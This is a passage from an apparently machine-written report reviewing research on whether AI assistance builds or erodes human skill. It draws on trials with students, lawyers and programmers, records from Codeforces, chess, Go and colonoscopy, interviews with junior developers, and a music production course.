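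These are percentages of the average score of students without AI. Suppose a class without AI gets 30 marks out of 100 on both the practice and the exam. The plain chatbot would raise the practice score to about 44 and lower the exam score to about 25. The tutor would raise the practice score to 68 and leave the exam score at 30.

The trial is an unusually clear example of better practice without more learning, since the students whose practice improved most showed no gain in the exam. Students with the tutor thought they had done better in the exam than the others, and students with the plain chatbot did not notice that they had done worse.

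Many students with the plain chatbot asked it for the answer, which is substitute use. The chatbot was wrong about half the time, but the students got so few problems right on their own that accepting its answers still raised their practice scores. The novice in the worked example likewise gained from an AI she could hardly check. However, these students had done little of the work on the problems the exam would soon cover.

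The tutor gave hints instead of answers, but it also had correct solutions supplied by teachers, so it made far fewer mistakes than the plain chatbot. Either difference could explain the results, so the trial does not establish that hints protect learning and answers harm it. Repeating the trial with a model of late 2026, which would get nearly all of these problems right without help, would show whether the harm came from wrong answers or from getting answers at all. If it came from getting answers, a better model might do more harm, because copying from it would almost always work.

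The tutor prevented harm, but students who used it learned no more than students with a textbook. Later trials of tools that give feedback may show whether a better-designed tool can teach more than a textbook.

### Law students who used AI for the early work

In April 2026, Daniel Schwarcz, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, and colleagues reported a trial in which law students drew a legal rule out of several sources, applied it to a set of facts, and later revised their work. Students who used AI for the first stage went on to do at least as well as the others when working without AI, and apparently better.

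This is less surprising than it sounds because of the order of the stages. Suppose a student has to work out from a court's rulings on four dog bites when an owner is liable. If an AI helps her reach a clear and correct rule, she takes it into the next stage, where she must decide alone whether it covers her own client, whose dog knocked someone over without biting. Her later work could be better because she understood the law better or because she had a better rule to apply. In either case, the improvement would not show that she could now synthesise a new set of rulings by herself, since the later stages did not require that.

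The programmers who had the AI write their code then took a quiz about that code, so the quiz covered the part of the work they had skipped.

Schwarcz sees more risk in using AI for revision. This makes sense because by then a student has put her own reasoning on the page, and a fluent rewrite can replace it. She can judge whether the rewrite is better only if she understands why she wrote what she did.

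In the American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?*, Schwarcz argues that lawyers already have the skills to use AI well because their training teaches them to question what they hear and ask about counterarguments. If so, law students may use AI as a complement more readily than most beginners. This is the opinion of someone who trains lawyers, and the trial did not compare them with anyone else.

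### Patent lawyers after three months

In the other three trials, people used AI for a few hours at most before the test. Autor, Rodchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI Assistance Enhance or Erode Expertise?*, followed lawyers who could use AI in their daily work for three months, then tested them on something very close to evaluation ability.

The lawyers write patent applications. The important part of an application is its claims, the sentences that define what the owner can stop other people from copying. If a claim says that a folding chair "must" have a steel hinge, a competitor can sell the same chair with a plastic one. Patent lawyers call such limiting words "patent profanity" and look for them when they review each other's drafts.

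*Google과 NBER이 공개한 특허변호사 133명과 AI의 협업 실험 결과* (Park, 2026), a summary in Korean, describes the trial's design. Google invited 24 law firms that do patent work for it, and 11 took part. The researchers randomly assigned 133 of their lawyers, giving 90 an unreleased Google writing tool called InFlow. It could rewrite a passage on request, comment on a draft from the point of view of an editor or an expert, and look for inconsistencies. Google updated it several times during the trial, which ran from May 2025 to February 2026, and at one point switched its main chat model to Gemini 2.5 Pro. The other 43 lawyers worked with their usual legal software and got InFlow only after the trial.

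Each lawyer had three tasks. About 10 days after the start, and again after about 90, they wrote part of a patent application from an inventor's notes and drawings. Also at 90 days, they corrected an error-filled draft that the researchers had generated with AI and wrote comments on its strengths and weaknesses. Nobody could use AI for this third task. Two lawyers from an outside firm scored each piece of work without knowing who had used AI.

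| Task | AI allowed | Finished, without InFlow | Finished, with InFlow | Effect of having InFlow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft, 10 days | InFlow group only | 35 of 43 | 70 of 90 | 0.34 SD better |
| Draft, 90 days | InFlow group only | 31 of 43 | 67 of 90 | 0.38 SD better |
| Review, 90 days | Nobody | 29 of 43 | 62 of 90 | Seniors 0.45 SD better, juniors no average gain |

An effect of 0.34 SD on the drafts would move a lawyer up about ten places in a ranking of a hundred peers. Lawyers with less than seven years' experience gained more than senior ones. Less experienced workers also gained more in the customer support trial.

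The review reversed the pattern. Senior lawyers who had worked with InFlow for three months did better than seniors who had not. Juniors did no better on average, but Google Research's *Does better work always mean better workers?* reports that more of them got high scores and more got low ones. Autor told Fortune that only lawyers who "already had foundational mental models" had improved their underlying skills (Lichtenberg, 2026, *The economist behind the ‘China shock’ says AI is a paradoxical ‘skill-disequalizer’*). He made a very similar argument in 2024 about the need for a foundation.

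The likely explanation is that seniors who read the tool's suggestions every day were practising review. A senior who sees "must" in a suggested claim strikes it out and gets a little quicker at spotting it, while a junior who doesn't know why the word is dangerous leaves it in and learns nothing. Another possibility is that the test suited the seniors, since reviewing drafts without AI is a bigger part of their normal work than of a junior's.

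### How much weight the junior lawyers can bear

Only 24 juniors did the review, and only seven of them had worked without InFlow. If each lawyer counts as one score and scores vary equally in every group, the margin of error on the juniors' result is roughly 0.9 SD in either direction. The juniors could have gained or lost as much as the seniors gained, and the trial would probably have missed it. The margin on the seniors' result is about 0.5 SD, roughly the size of their gain. Autor and colleagues can narrow these margins by allowing for differences between firms, but not by enough to make a comparison with seven people reliable.

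The claim that AI widens skill gaps also requires clear evidence that seniors gained more than juniors. The trial found a gain for seniors and no visible gain for juniors, but the difference between those results has a margin of error of about 1 SD. So the trial offers some evidence that seniors learned from working with AI, and much weaker evidence that juniors learned less than seniors.

The wider spread of the juniors' scores is even weaker evidence. The 17 juniors with InFlow would usually cover a wider range than the seven without it even if the tool did nothing, because there are more of them. If scores are normally distributed, the expected range is about 3.6 SD for 17 people and 2.7 SD for seven. The split resembles what Aouad and colleagues' model predicts when some people can check the AI's work and others can't, and it may be real. But with so few people, three or four unusual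 lawyers could produce it.

About a third of the lawyers in each group dropped out before the review. The similar rates are reassuring, but the lawyers who left one group may have differed from those who left the other. If two busy, able juniors had dropped out of the group without InFlow, that alone could have changed the result.

Autor (2025), *AI & Expertise research with patent lawyers*, registered a stronger test, in which up to 350 lawyers would review drafts near the start as well as at the end. The trial as run had only one review, at the end, so nobody knows how well these lawyers could review a draft beforehand, and "gain" here means only that one group scored higher than another. According to the registration, the group with AI was twice as large partly to meet Google's goals for acquiring users. An even split would not have helped much, because the main problem was the small number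 of juniors. With 12 juniors in each group, the margin would still have been over 0.8 SD.

Google supplied the tool, and Lichtenberg reports that it also ran the trial and paid its direct costs, that Autor's six co-authors work there, and that the participating firms earn money by drafting its patents. Google's lawyers also helped write the scoring criteria. Google describes the paper as independent research that Autor did during a fellowship at the company. The outside lawyers' blind scoring is a good safeguard, but the finding that the tool improved drafts calls for more caution than the finding about juniors, which Google had no obvious reason to want.

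The review scores also don't separate finding errors from correcting them well, because the outside lawyers rated the quality of the work and did not count how many planted errors each person caught. A lawyer who found every error but corrected them clumsily could score the same as one who missed some and wrote well. Nordqvist (2026), in *AI improved patent drafts, but lasting skill gains depended on experience*, adds that three months is too short to show what AI does to a career. Nobody asked the juniors to write a draft without AI at the end, so the trial cannot show whether they had become better or worse at drafting, which is most of their work.

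### Why the results differ

The trials differ in which work people handed to the AI and in what the later test asked them to do.

| Trial | What the AI did for them | What they later did alone | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shen and Tamkin | Wrote code for some, explained it for others | Explained, read and debugged similar code | 15 percentage points lower |
| Bastani and colleagues, plain chatbot | Gave solutions | Solved similar problems | 17% lower |
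| Bastani and colleagues, tutor | Gave hints | Solved similar problems | No different |
| Minnesota law students | Helped to draw a rule out of the sources | Applied the rule to facts | No worse, perhaps better |
| Autor and colleagues, seniors | Helped with drafting | Corrected a faulty draft | 0.45 SD higher |
| Autor and colleagues, juniors | Helped with drafting | Corrected a faulty draft | No gain on average |

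People did worse when the test covered a step that the AI had done for them. Students with the plain chatbot let it solve problems and then had to solve problems themselves. The programmers who lost the most let the AI write or fix their code and then had to answer questions about how such code works. The law students, by contrast, handed over one step and then did a different one. This explanation was devised after the results were known, and it is based on only four trials. The mathematics trial gives it some experimental support because students were randomly assigned to get solutions or hints.

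It also matters whether the test asks people to make something or to judge it. The school exam tested making, the Trio quiz tested mostly understanding and judging, and the patent review tested judging and repair. The Trio result fits Osano's worry that students who stop doing the work won't learn to check it. The senior patent lawyers' result does not, because they handed over some of their drafting and still got better at review. But they had written patents by hand for years before InFlow arrived and would not forget how in three months, whereas the Trio programmers had never done the work the AI did for them.

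This suggests that prior knowledge helps, but it has to be knowledge of the particular work. The lawyers could find fault with a patent because they had seven years of patent experience, but the programmers' seven years of Python did not help them with the concepts specific to Trio. General experience probably helps a person use AI sensibly, by asking for explanations and distrusting easy answers, but it doesn't enable her to see what is wrong with a draft in a field she has never worked in.

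None of the trials tested people again after a period without the tool. The school exam and the Trio quiz came within the hour, and the patent lawyers did their review while the InFlow group still had the tool for everyday work. The trials measure what people could do alone at that moment, and evidence of what happens over years has to come from the records of programmers, chess players and doctors.

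The four trials also did not include complete beginners, for whom the question matters most. The schoolchildren had just had a lesson on the topic, the programmers knew their language, and the law students and lawyers had professional training.

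## Records and interviews from programming, chess and medicine

The longest of these trials ran for three months, but people take years to become good programmers, chess players or doctors. Contest results and hospital registers can cover those years. Most people in these records chose how to use AI, so the records can show that a way of using it is correlated with a result, but seldom that one caused the other.

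### Programmers on an open practice site

Codeforces is a website where anyone can practise programming problems and enter contests several times a week. A program tests each solution and reports whether it is correct. Only contest results count towards a user's rating, which, like a chess rating, measures strength relative to other users. Nobody supervises the users, and the site cannot enforce the ban on AI in contests that it introduced in September 2024.

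Yao (2026), in *When the Scaffold Stays On*, followed 10,419 Codeforces users from 2018 to 2025. Of these, 2,480 had also reached the finals of a contest that keeps AI out, either the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), for university teams of three, or the International Olympiad in Informatics, for school pupils. Finalists must first qualify, and almost all finals are held in person, under supervision and without contestants' own devices.

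Codeforces does not record whether a user had help from AI, so Yao infers it from how people practise. Programmers who write their own solutions often fail at first, look for the bug and try again within minutes. A solution pasted from an AI often passes the first time, and if it fails, the programmer may be slow to repair code she did not write. Yao therefore gives a high score for AI-style practice to users who solve more problems on the first attempt, need fewer attempts per problem, and retry less often within half an hour of a failure.

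A careful programmer who tests her code before submitting it would also get a high score. Yao checked whether the score just measures skill, and found that before AI tools existed, better programmers had slightly lower scores. Other checks give less support to the idea that AI caused the change in practice. Users who joined after GitHub Copilot came out in June 2021 moved further towards AI-style practice than users who had joined by 2018. But there was no abrupt change when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and users who had joined between 2019 and mid-2021 practised in much the same way at the same stage of their careers. The newest and oldest users did not differ on the easiest problems, which AI was most likely to solve at once. Yao concludes that AI alone does not explain the shift. The score probably reflects AI use, but it also reflects other habits.

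### Slower progress on the site, better scores in the finals

Yao then looked at the 6,690 users who kept practising regularly after ChatGPT's release. Their ratings were on average about 300 points higher after the release than before it. Among the 5,283 who were not finalists, a user whose score for AI-style practice was one standard deviation higher gained about 18 fewer points than another user with the same starting rating. This difference is small, since someone 18 points stronger than her opponent can expect to win about 52.6% of the time instead of 50%. Yao found no clear penalty among the 1,407 finalists, for whom the best estimate is a loss of about 4 points, with a margin of error from a loss of 16 to a gain of 9.

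The penalty for non-finalists was larger for people who joined later. On the same scale, it was about 6 points for users who joined by 2018 (small enough to be due to chance), 16 for those who joined between 2019 and mid-2021, and 34 for those who joined after Copilot came out. This pattern is the best reason to think AI is involved, because the first group had learned to program before these tools existed.

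At the ICPC finals, by contrast, among 67 finalists who had joined Codeforces after Copilot's release, those whose practice had moved further towards the AI style were in teams that solved more problems. A shift larger by one standard deviation was associated with about 0.16 more problems solved, against an average of 4.8. The three members of a team share one score, so it is a rough measure of any one person's skill. The strength of the evidence also depends on the statistical method, with the probability of seeing a link this strong by chance alone ranging from 3% to 18%.

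Yao reconciles the two results by arguing that qualifying rounds keep out the people who let AI do their practice. In Yao's model, unaided skill grows with effort, and AI makes each hour of effort more productive, but someone who makes no effort gains no skill however much she uses AI. A simple formula with these properties is

skill = effort × (1 + AI use)

where effort and AI use each run from 0 to 1. Suppose that Ana works hard and has the AI explain her mistakes, so her skill is 1 × 2 = 2. Ben works equally hard without AI and reaches 1. Carl has the AI write everything and stays at 0. If the contest admits anyone with a skill of at least 1, Ana and Ben get in and Carl does not. Among the finalists, more AI-style practice then goes with more skill, because Ana is better than Ben. On the open site, where there may be many Carls, it can go with less.

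The account was built to fit results like these, and the benefit to people like Ana is one of its assumptions. The main evidence for that benefit in Yao's data is the finding about the 67 ICPC finalists. Yao also cannot tell whether the finalists would have practised with effort anyway or did so because they knew that AI would not be allowed. A test without AI would change how people learn in the second case, but in the first it would only identify those who had learned.

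### Other explanations for the Codeforces results

Finalists have coaches, teammates and carefully chosen problems, any of which could protect them from a bad practice habit. They were also more likely than other users to stop practising on the site, and Yao excluded 43% of them for too little recent practice, compared with 34% of the others. When Yao relaxed that requirement, the finalists showed a penalty too. The absence of a penalty among finalists therefore depends partly on which of them had practised enough recently to be included.

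The score could also reflect a loss of interest. A bored user might retry failed problems less often and improve more slowly, with or without AI. Yao replies that, if so, users who moved towards this style over time should have gained less than other users, but on the open site they did not. This result also weakens the case against AI, because if people stopped learning when they took up AI, the users who changed their habits the most should have fallen behind. The penalty appears only when Yao compares users who practise differently, and such users can differ in other ways. Slow learners might be more likely to turn to AI, for example.

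The penalty was concentrated among weaker users. Yao found no sign of it among non-finalists who had ever reached a rating of 1,800, which is well above the average in the data. That fits Autor's view that AI builds on a foundation a person already has. However, slow learners are less likely to reach 1,800, so excluding everyone who never did could also hide slow learning.

Codeforces users can hardly miss their mistakes, because they find out at once whether a solution works. So if AI did slow them down, the cause was probably more a loss of practice than an inability to judge the result. A test of the outcome lets a learner safely hand a problem to AI, but she still hasn't solved it herself. The Python programmers in Shen and Tamkin's trial, who let the AI write and fix their code, seem to have lost practice in the same way.

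### Chess computers as practice partners

Chess players have trained with machines for much longer. According to INSEAD Knowledge's *Mastering the Game*, chess computers became popular in Western countries after the late 1970s, while players in the Soviet Union could not get them because of microchip shortages. In *Training with AI*, Gaessler and Piezunka (2023) used this difference and data on over 20,000 players and 500,000 tournament games to estimate how the machines affected people's play. They found that players with access to chess computers improved, because a machine could stand in for human opponents, who were often hard to find.

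Yao puts the gain at roughly 11 rating points a year, mostly among lower-rated players, with no change for players at world-champion level. If the gain accumulated for five years, a player who had won half of her games against an opponent would win about 58%. The estimate depends on nothing else having changed differently for Western and Soviet players in those years, which is hard to check.

Players who trained with chess computers did not learn to exploit the particular mistakes that humans make, because the computers did not make them. This is a much smaller problem than losing the practice itself. A chess computer replaces the opponent, but the learner still chooses their own moves, so in this report's terms it is a clear case of complement use.

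### What a modern engine adds

Modern chess programs, called engines, can estimate how good any position is far more accurately than any human. Suppose a club player trades off her bishop on move 23, and the engine's estimate of her winning chances falls from 60% to 35%. She knows where she went wrong, but not why. To find out, she can take the move back, try others and see how the engine replies. The engine can assess play well above her level, and she has still made every decision herself before she sees its estimates.

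Two features of chess make this possible. First, the game has a clear winner. A learner can tell that an engine plays better than she does without understanding its moves, because it beats her and everyone she knows. She can therefore use results to test the engine's judgment as well as her own play, which solves the problem of choosing an expert that Goldman described. Music has no such contest to settle whether a mixing assistant has better taste than a sound engineer. Second, tournaments ban engines, so if a player copies their moves at home without understanding them, it will soon show in her results.

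Records from the board game Go suggest that even professionals can learn from a machine. In March 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat one of the world's best players. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (2023) covers more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021, all scored by a Go program stronger than any human. The moves improved significantly after AlphaGo's win, and players also made more moves that nobody had tried before.

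Choi, Kang and colleagues (2023), in *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, studied 749,190 professional moves made around the time a strong Go program became publicly available. Move quality rose, most of all early in the game, and players' moves matched the program's more often.

An AI did the scoring in both studies, so "better" partly means "more like the AI". This matters less than it would in music, because programs that reliably beat humans are good judges of moves. The gains early in the game are harder to interpret. Choi and colleagues stress that players face the most uncertainty then, but opening positions also recur often, so players can memorise the program's replies. A professional who has memorised 20 strong opening moves plays better, but she may be no better at judging an unfamiliar position.

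Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, extracted chess concepts from AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned the game by playing against itself, and looked for ones that human players did not seem to know. They showed four top grandmasters positions that illustrated these concepts, and the grandmasters got better at solving such positions. This small study shows that people can learn from a machine that plays better than they do. It does not show how well an ordinary player would learn this way, since grandmasters have unusually extensive knowledge that helps them understand new ideas.

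### Doctors who worked with AI on some days and without it on others

In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the large bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI tools analyze the video and draw a box around anything that looks suspicious. The usual measure of a doctor's skill is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Patients whose doctors have higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later.

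In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI tool, Olympus's ENDO-AID, at the end of 2021. The tool was then on for some days and off for others. The researchers compared examinations without AI in the three months before the tool arrived with examinations on the "off" days in the three months after. The detection rate fell from 28.4% (226 of 795 patients) to 22.4% (145 of 648), a fall of 6.0 percentage points (margin of error 1.6 to 10.5).

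Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and their average experience was about 27 years. The finding therefore concerns a possible loss of existing skill, whereas the argument about learners concerns skill they never build.

The before-and-after comparison could be misleading because conditions at the centres also changed. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, which let the four centres take more patients from their waiting lists. Examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, points out that tiredness or a tighter schedule could lower detection. He also doubts that doctors with 27 years of experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggests that they may have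 changed their habits instead.

The patients may have changed too. Those in the second period were slightly younger, and adenomas are much rarer in people under 60. The fall remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age, sex and some other differences, but they could not adjust for everything and may have missed something important. With the tool on, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, a smaller share than they had found without AI a few months earlier. Either the doctors' own attention had slipped too far for the tool to make up for it, or fewer of the new patients had adenomas.

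Budzyń and colleagues favour the first explanation. Randomised trials have found that AI raises detection, but they suggest that some of that gain may come from a weakened comparison group, if doctors who are used to AI get worse without it.

The fall was also uneven. The rate dropped from 37.5% to 22.4% for the five women doctors and from 25.2% to 22.4% for the 14 men, and the women account for about two thirds of the total drop. Rates also fell most at the two centres where they had been highest. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that regression to the mean, the same statistical effect that critics raised against Kruger and Dunning, could explain the large drops at those centres. The doctors found advanced adenomas, the most dangerous kind, about as often as before.

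### Colonoscopy studies with a different result

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of lost skill only in the Polish study. The closest thing to a repeat is a Norwegian study, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026). It followed 13 doctors as they worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. Seven were inexperienced, having done between 100 and 1,000 colonoscopies. The study measured the share of examinations in which the doctor found a growth of at least 5 mm, so its rates are not directly comparable with the Polish ones.

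| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budzyń and colleagues, 19 experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Pedersen and colleagues, 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Pedersen and colleagues, 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The inexperienced doctors found more growths while they had the tool, and the experienced ones did not. As in the customer support trial, the tool helped the less skilled. After it was removed, the inexperienced group's rate was still higher than at the start, but mainly because the examinations were divided differently among the doctors. The three who had found the fewest growths at the start did 25 or fewer examinations each in the last phase, which raised the group's average. The difference disappeared when Pedersen and colleagues adjusted for which doctor did each examination, and they conclude that the doctors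 had neither gained nor lost skill.

The Norwegian doctors all went through the phases in the same order, so the effect of AI in this study may also be mixed up with the effect of time. The results for the experienced doctors are compatible with anything between a fall to about 23% and a rise to about 31%, so they don't rule out a loss somewhat smaller than the Polish one. Both studies may also be right. The Polish doctors switched between working with and without the tool from day to day, and could easily have carried relaxed attention from days with it into days without it. The Norwegian doctors knew the tool was gone and may have gone back to looking as hard as before.

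*The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) examined how well doctors trained with AI perform without it. It compared six doctors in Kraków, three trained with the AI tool ENDO-AID and three without. In the first 1,000 examinations that each doctor did alone and without AI, the AI-trained doctors found adenomas in 35.5% of patients, compared with 30.3% for the others. They also took about a minute longer over each examination, which Orzeszko and colleagues think is a habit formed by the tool's frequent alerts.

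This result is less certain than the 6,000 patients make it look, because the comparison is really between three doctors and three others, and one unusually careful doctor in the first group could account for much of the difference. Still, the direction is the opposite of what people fear. A possible reason is that a trainee looks at the screen herself while the tool points out what she has overlooked, so it corrects her within a second of the mistake. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* describes a further study, by Okumura and colleagues, as a reassuring signal for this kind of tool.

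### Other work in which machines took over a step

Yao cites several earlier studies that distinguish between tools that let people keep practicing a skill and tools that don't. With surgical robots, the expert at the controls no longer needed the trainee's help, so trainees got less practice and some had to learn in unofficial ways. People at an accounting firm who relied on automated software lost expertise in tasks for which they were still responsible. AI route suggestions made less skilled taxi drivers more productive without making them more skilled.

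The evidence from customer support looks more encouraging. Agents in Brynjolfsson and colleagues' study sometimes lost their AI assistant to technical failures. During these outages, those who had used it still handled chats faster than they had before they got it. Some of the improvement might have come from ordinary experience, but they could at least still do the job without the tool.

### Junior developers who delegate only what they can check

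Records show what people did but not why. *Verification-Conditioned Use* (Bastos and Ribeiro, 2026) reports interviews with 13 interns and junior software developers in Brazil. Nearly all of them said they decide whether to use AI mainly by whether they could check the result, and that deadlines and the difficulty of the task matter less. One said she would never use AI for something she had never done, because she "won't know if it's right or wrong."

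Programmers apply the argument about evaluation in their own work. They tend to give AI web page layouts, simple data operations and automated tests, and to keep decisions about a system's overall design and the client's business rules for themselves. Two of them used AI for work they did not understand. One used it to connect an app to Google Maps, had a colleague check the work, and still felt uneasy. The other let it write a business rule for a financial project. The client noticed an error in the rule, and the team had to undo operations.

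If beginners follow this rule, they give up much of what AI could do for them. Like the novice in the worked example, they could gain a great deal from a reliable AI on work they do badly alone. A junior developer who avoids AI on such tasks is safe from bad output but gets little help where she needs it most. She does the unfamiliar work by hand, though, which is how she would learn it.

The interviews also suggest that the rule is looser than it sounds. The developers' list of tasks for AI includes external libraries that they don't think are worth studying, and so don't know well. One developer said he would not hand a library to AI if he already knew it, which is nearly the opposite of the rule. Perhaps these developers count testing the outcome as checking, such as seeing whether code that uses an unfamiliar library runs. But code that implements a business rule can run without errors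 and still get the rule wrong.

Most of the interviewees thought they learned less deeply with AI. One said he forgets what AI teaches him much more easily than what he would learn by making a mistake and searching for the answer. In 12 of the 13 interviews, the developers had stopped asking senior colleagues how to do things and now asked whether what they had done suited the project. This could be a better use of the seniors' time, but Bastos and Ribeiro warn that mentors could stop hearing the basic questions that used to show them what a junior doesn't understand.

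Bastos and Ribeiro describe a "formative paradox" in which employers now want juniors who can judge code, but juniors increasingly leave to AI the coding that used to teach them that judgement. This is Catalini and colleagues' missing junior loop from the junior's point of view.

### What people say about their own checking

Interviews are good evidence of what people notice and which rules they believe they should follow, but poor evidence of how well they follow them. Nearly all of the developers said AI makes people dependent, and nearly all denied it had happened to them, though they can't all be exceptions. One described colleagues as hostages to their prompts and himself as someone who uses AI to learn. METR's experienced programmers were similarly wrong when they thought AI had sped them up. The sample was also small and came largely through the first interviewer's own contacts.

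Hümmer, Durner and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck*, combined such questions with a test. They surveyed students and staff at a German university in three rounds over six months, with 21, 36 and 23 participants. Each round included four mathematics problems, from a simple percentage to an optimisation problem with several constraints. Participants who used ChatGPT also said whether they believed their solution was correct and whether they could prove it.

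By the third survey, 96% of participants used AI every day, up from 52% in the first. They were most likely to use it for problems they called difficult (74%), and less likely for those they called simple (57%) or complex (48%). The share of correct answers fell from 95% on the easiest problem to 48% on the hardest. On the hardest problem, the share who believed they were right was about 35 percentage points higher than the share who were right, while fewer thought they could prove it. Hümmer and colleagues conclude that the main difficulty has moved from finding solutions to checking them.

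The data do not support such a strong conclusion. People get harder problems wrong more often whether or not they use AI, and there was no comparison group without AI. In a group of 23, one person's answer changes a percentage by more than four points. Some participants left between surveys and new ones joined, so the apparent changes over six months may partly reflect differences in who took part. The share of women, for example, rose from 33% in the second survey to 61% in the third.

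Most importantly for the question of evaluation, nobody measured how well participants could check a solution. They only said whether they thought they could. The gap between belief and correctness is still informative, and it is consistent with people's overestimates when using ChatGPT on law school admission questions. But a person who says she cannot prove an answer may be honest about a hard problem, and that doubt is useful. Hümmer and colleagues suggest a better test, which is to give people AI solutions with deliberate errors and see how many they find.

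## Beginners making music with AI: field study and listening tests

Someone who makes a song cannot use a contest result or a test program to check whether it is good. If trouble judging their own work limits what beginners get from AI in any field, it should do so in music. But she has listened to music all her life, while few beginning programmers have spent years reading code.

### What producing a track involves

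Making a song for release usually takes five kinds of work:

- Composing is writing the melody, the chords and often the words.
- Arranging is deciding which instruments play and when.
- Recording captures each voice or instrument, usually on a track of its own.
- Mixing blends those tracks into one recording.
- Mastering adjusts the overall loudness and tone of the finished mix so that it sounds right on phones, car radios and large speakers.

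Most people now do this in a digital audio workstation, a program such as Ableton Live that shows the tracks as strips along a timeline.

The fundamentals of music production are mostly listening skills. A producer has to notice when one part hides another, when two parts are out of tune, and when a drum comes in late. She also needs to understand tools such as equalisation, which turns chosen ranges of pitch up or down. If a guitar covers the words of a song, an engineer may turn the guitar down only in the range where the voice is strongest.

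Compression narrows the gap between loud and quiet sounds. A compressor with a threshold of −20 decibels and a ratio of 4 to 1 reduces whatever rises above the threshold to a quarter. A sung note at −12 decibels is 8 above the threshold and comes out 2 above it, at −18. A softer note at −24 passes through unchanged. The gap between the two notes shrinks from 12 decibels to 6, so the engineer can turn up the whole vocal without the loud notes jumping out. This is easy to calculate, but it takes practice to hear whether the singer now sounds steadier or just lifeless.

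### A ten-week course with AI tools

In *Exploring the Collaborative Co-Creation Process with AI* (2025), Fu, Newman and colleagues studied an undergraduate course at the University of Washington in spring 2024. Twenty students worked in teams of four to six, and each team had to release three songs on platforms such as Spotify. The instructors demonstrated MusicGen, a Meta model that turns a description into a clip of about 15 seconds, and let the students choose their own tools. Many used Suno, which generates whole songs. Others used AI to imitate singing voices, generate drum patterns or master their mixes.

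Nine students from three teams agreed to interviews after the course. Five had never produced music, two had done it for less than a year, and two for one to two years. Fu and colleagues also read the teams' plans, weekly logs and drafts.

People who start a creative project usually learn about the field before they have ideas worth developing. These students nearly skipped that stage. Their plans went straight from a theme to generating music, and none of the nine described a period of study. Some learned as they went. One team picked up terms for what they were hearing by feeding a generated clip into a program that described it in words, then using those words to ask another tool for music.

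The students generated music quickly but took a long time to choose from it. One team ran Suno about 50 times to find a melody. In another, each member brought ten to twenty versions to a meeting. The students had no criteria for choosing, so they mostly went by feel. One picked the fifth version of a beat because it felt right and ignored the later ones. Another said that at first "every idea was like a good idea", so her team combined them until the song had too many tracks and sounded cluttered.

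The pieces often did not fit together. One student found that the AI's chords used the black keys of a piano while his team sang on the white ones. Such parts can clash badly. For example, C major, which uses only white keys, shares just two notes with F sharp major, which uses all five black keys and two white ones. The student spent four to five hours editing chords by hand in Ableton. Other students complained that AI tools gave them finished audio files in which they could not change individual notes or instruments.

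The students easily heard that the key was wrong, though fixing it was hard, but they did not notice the clutter until they had built it. The student who fixed the chords was one of the two with more than a year's experience. AI had made it easy for everyone to contribute material, but someone who knew the fundamentals still had to turn it into a song.

A student's ability to judge AI output also varied with the kind of output. One student, who had no production experience but had been reading and speaking English for years, questioned every line of the AI's lyrics and threw out many as corny. But she thought the AI knew more than her team about mixing and mastering. The teams could have used each other as outside judges, but several students said they were too polite to criticise a classmate's ideas and found it much easier to reject the AI's.

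### What the course can and cannot tell us

All three teams released their songs, and the students considered the project a success. One said she would never have made a song without AI, so AI helped her a lot without requiring her to be a good judge of a mix.

Many of the students also saw the songs as their own achievement, even where AI had shaped much of the music. Fu and colleagues suspect that this inflated the students' view of their own ability. In another experiment, people who used ChatGPT on logic questions overestimated their actual scores. Nobody rated these songs, though, so we don't know whether the students were too proud of them.

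By the end, students often planned to rely more on themselves and less on AI next time, and they had moved towards tools with more adjustable settings. This suggests that they had learned where the AI fell short. However, these were only plans, and the course did not test what students could do alone.

The study has other limits. Fewer than half of the students gave interviews, and one of the researchers had been the course's teaching assistant. It had no comparison group working without AI, and beginners made cluttered mixes before AI too. The ten-week deadline would also have pushed any team to cut preparation short.

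### Music tools in late 2026

The tools of 2024 are out of date. Constantin (2026) reports in *Suno launches AI music models trained on licensed Warner and BMG catalogue* that Suno will retire all models before v6, which it released in September 2026. According to Suno's *Introducing v6* (2026), users can now use plain language to change one section of a song or a single word of the lyrics while keeping everything else. They can also isolate an instrument, or combine the vocals of one song with the drums of another. Suno also reports, in *Improvements to Studio* (2026), that an October update to its browser-based workstation finds the first beat of a generated clip more accurately and lets users stretch a clip to match a project's tempo.

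These are a company's descriptions of its product, not test results. If the features work as described, they would have solved the students' problem of audio they could not edit and saved them hours. They would help less with the clutter, because a user has to notice that a chorus is too thick before she can ask for a thinner one.

*Automatic Music Mixing using a Generative Model of Effect Embeddings* (2025) reports a test in which 12 volunteers, half with experience in audio production, mixing or mastering, compared an AI system's mixes of seven songs with a human engineer's. Overall, the AI's mixes came close to the human ones, but results varied greatly from song to song. A beginner who cannot mix could therefore gain a lot by accepting such a mix without listening to it first. The strength of this evidence depends partly on how well the less experienced listeners could judge a mix.

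### What untrained ears can judge

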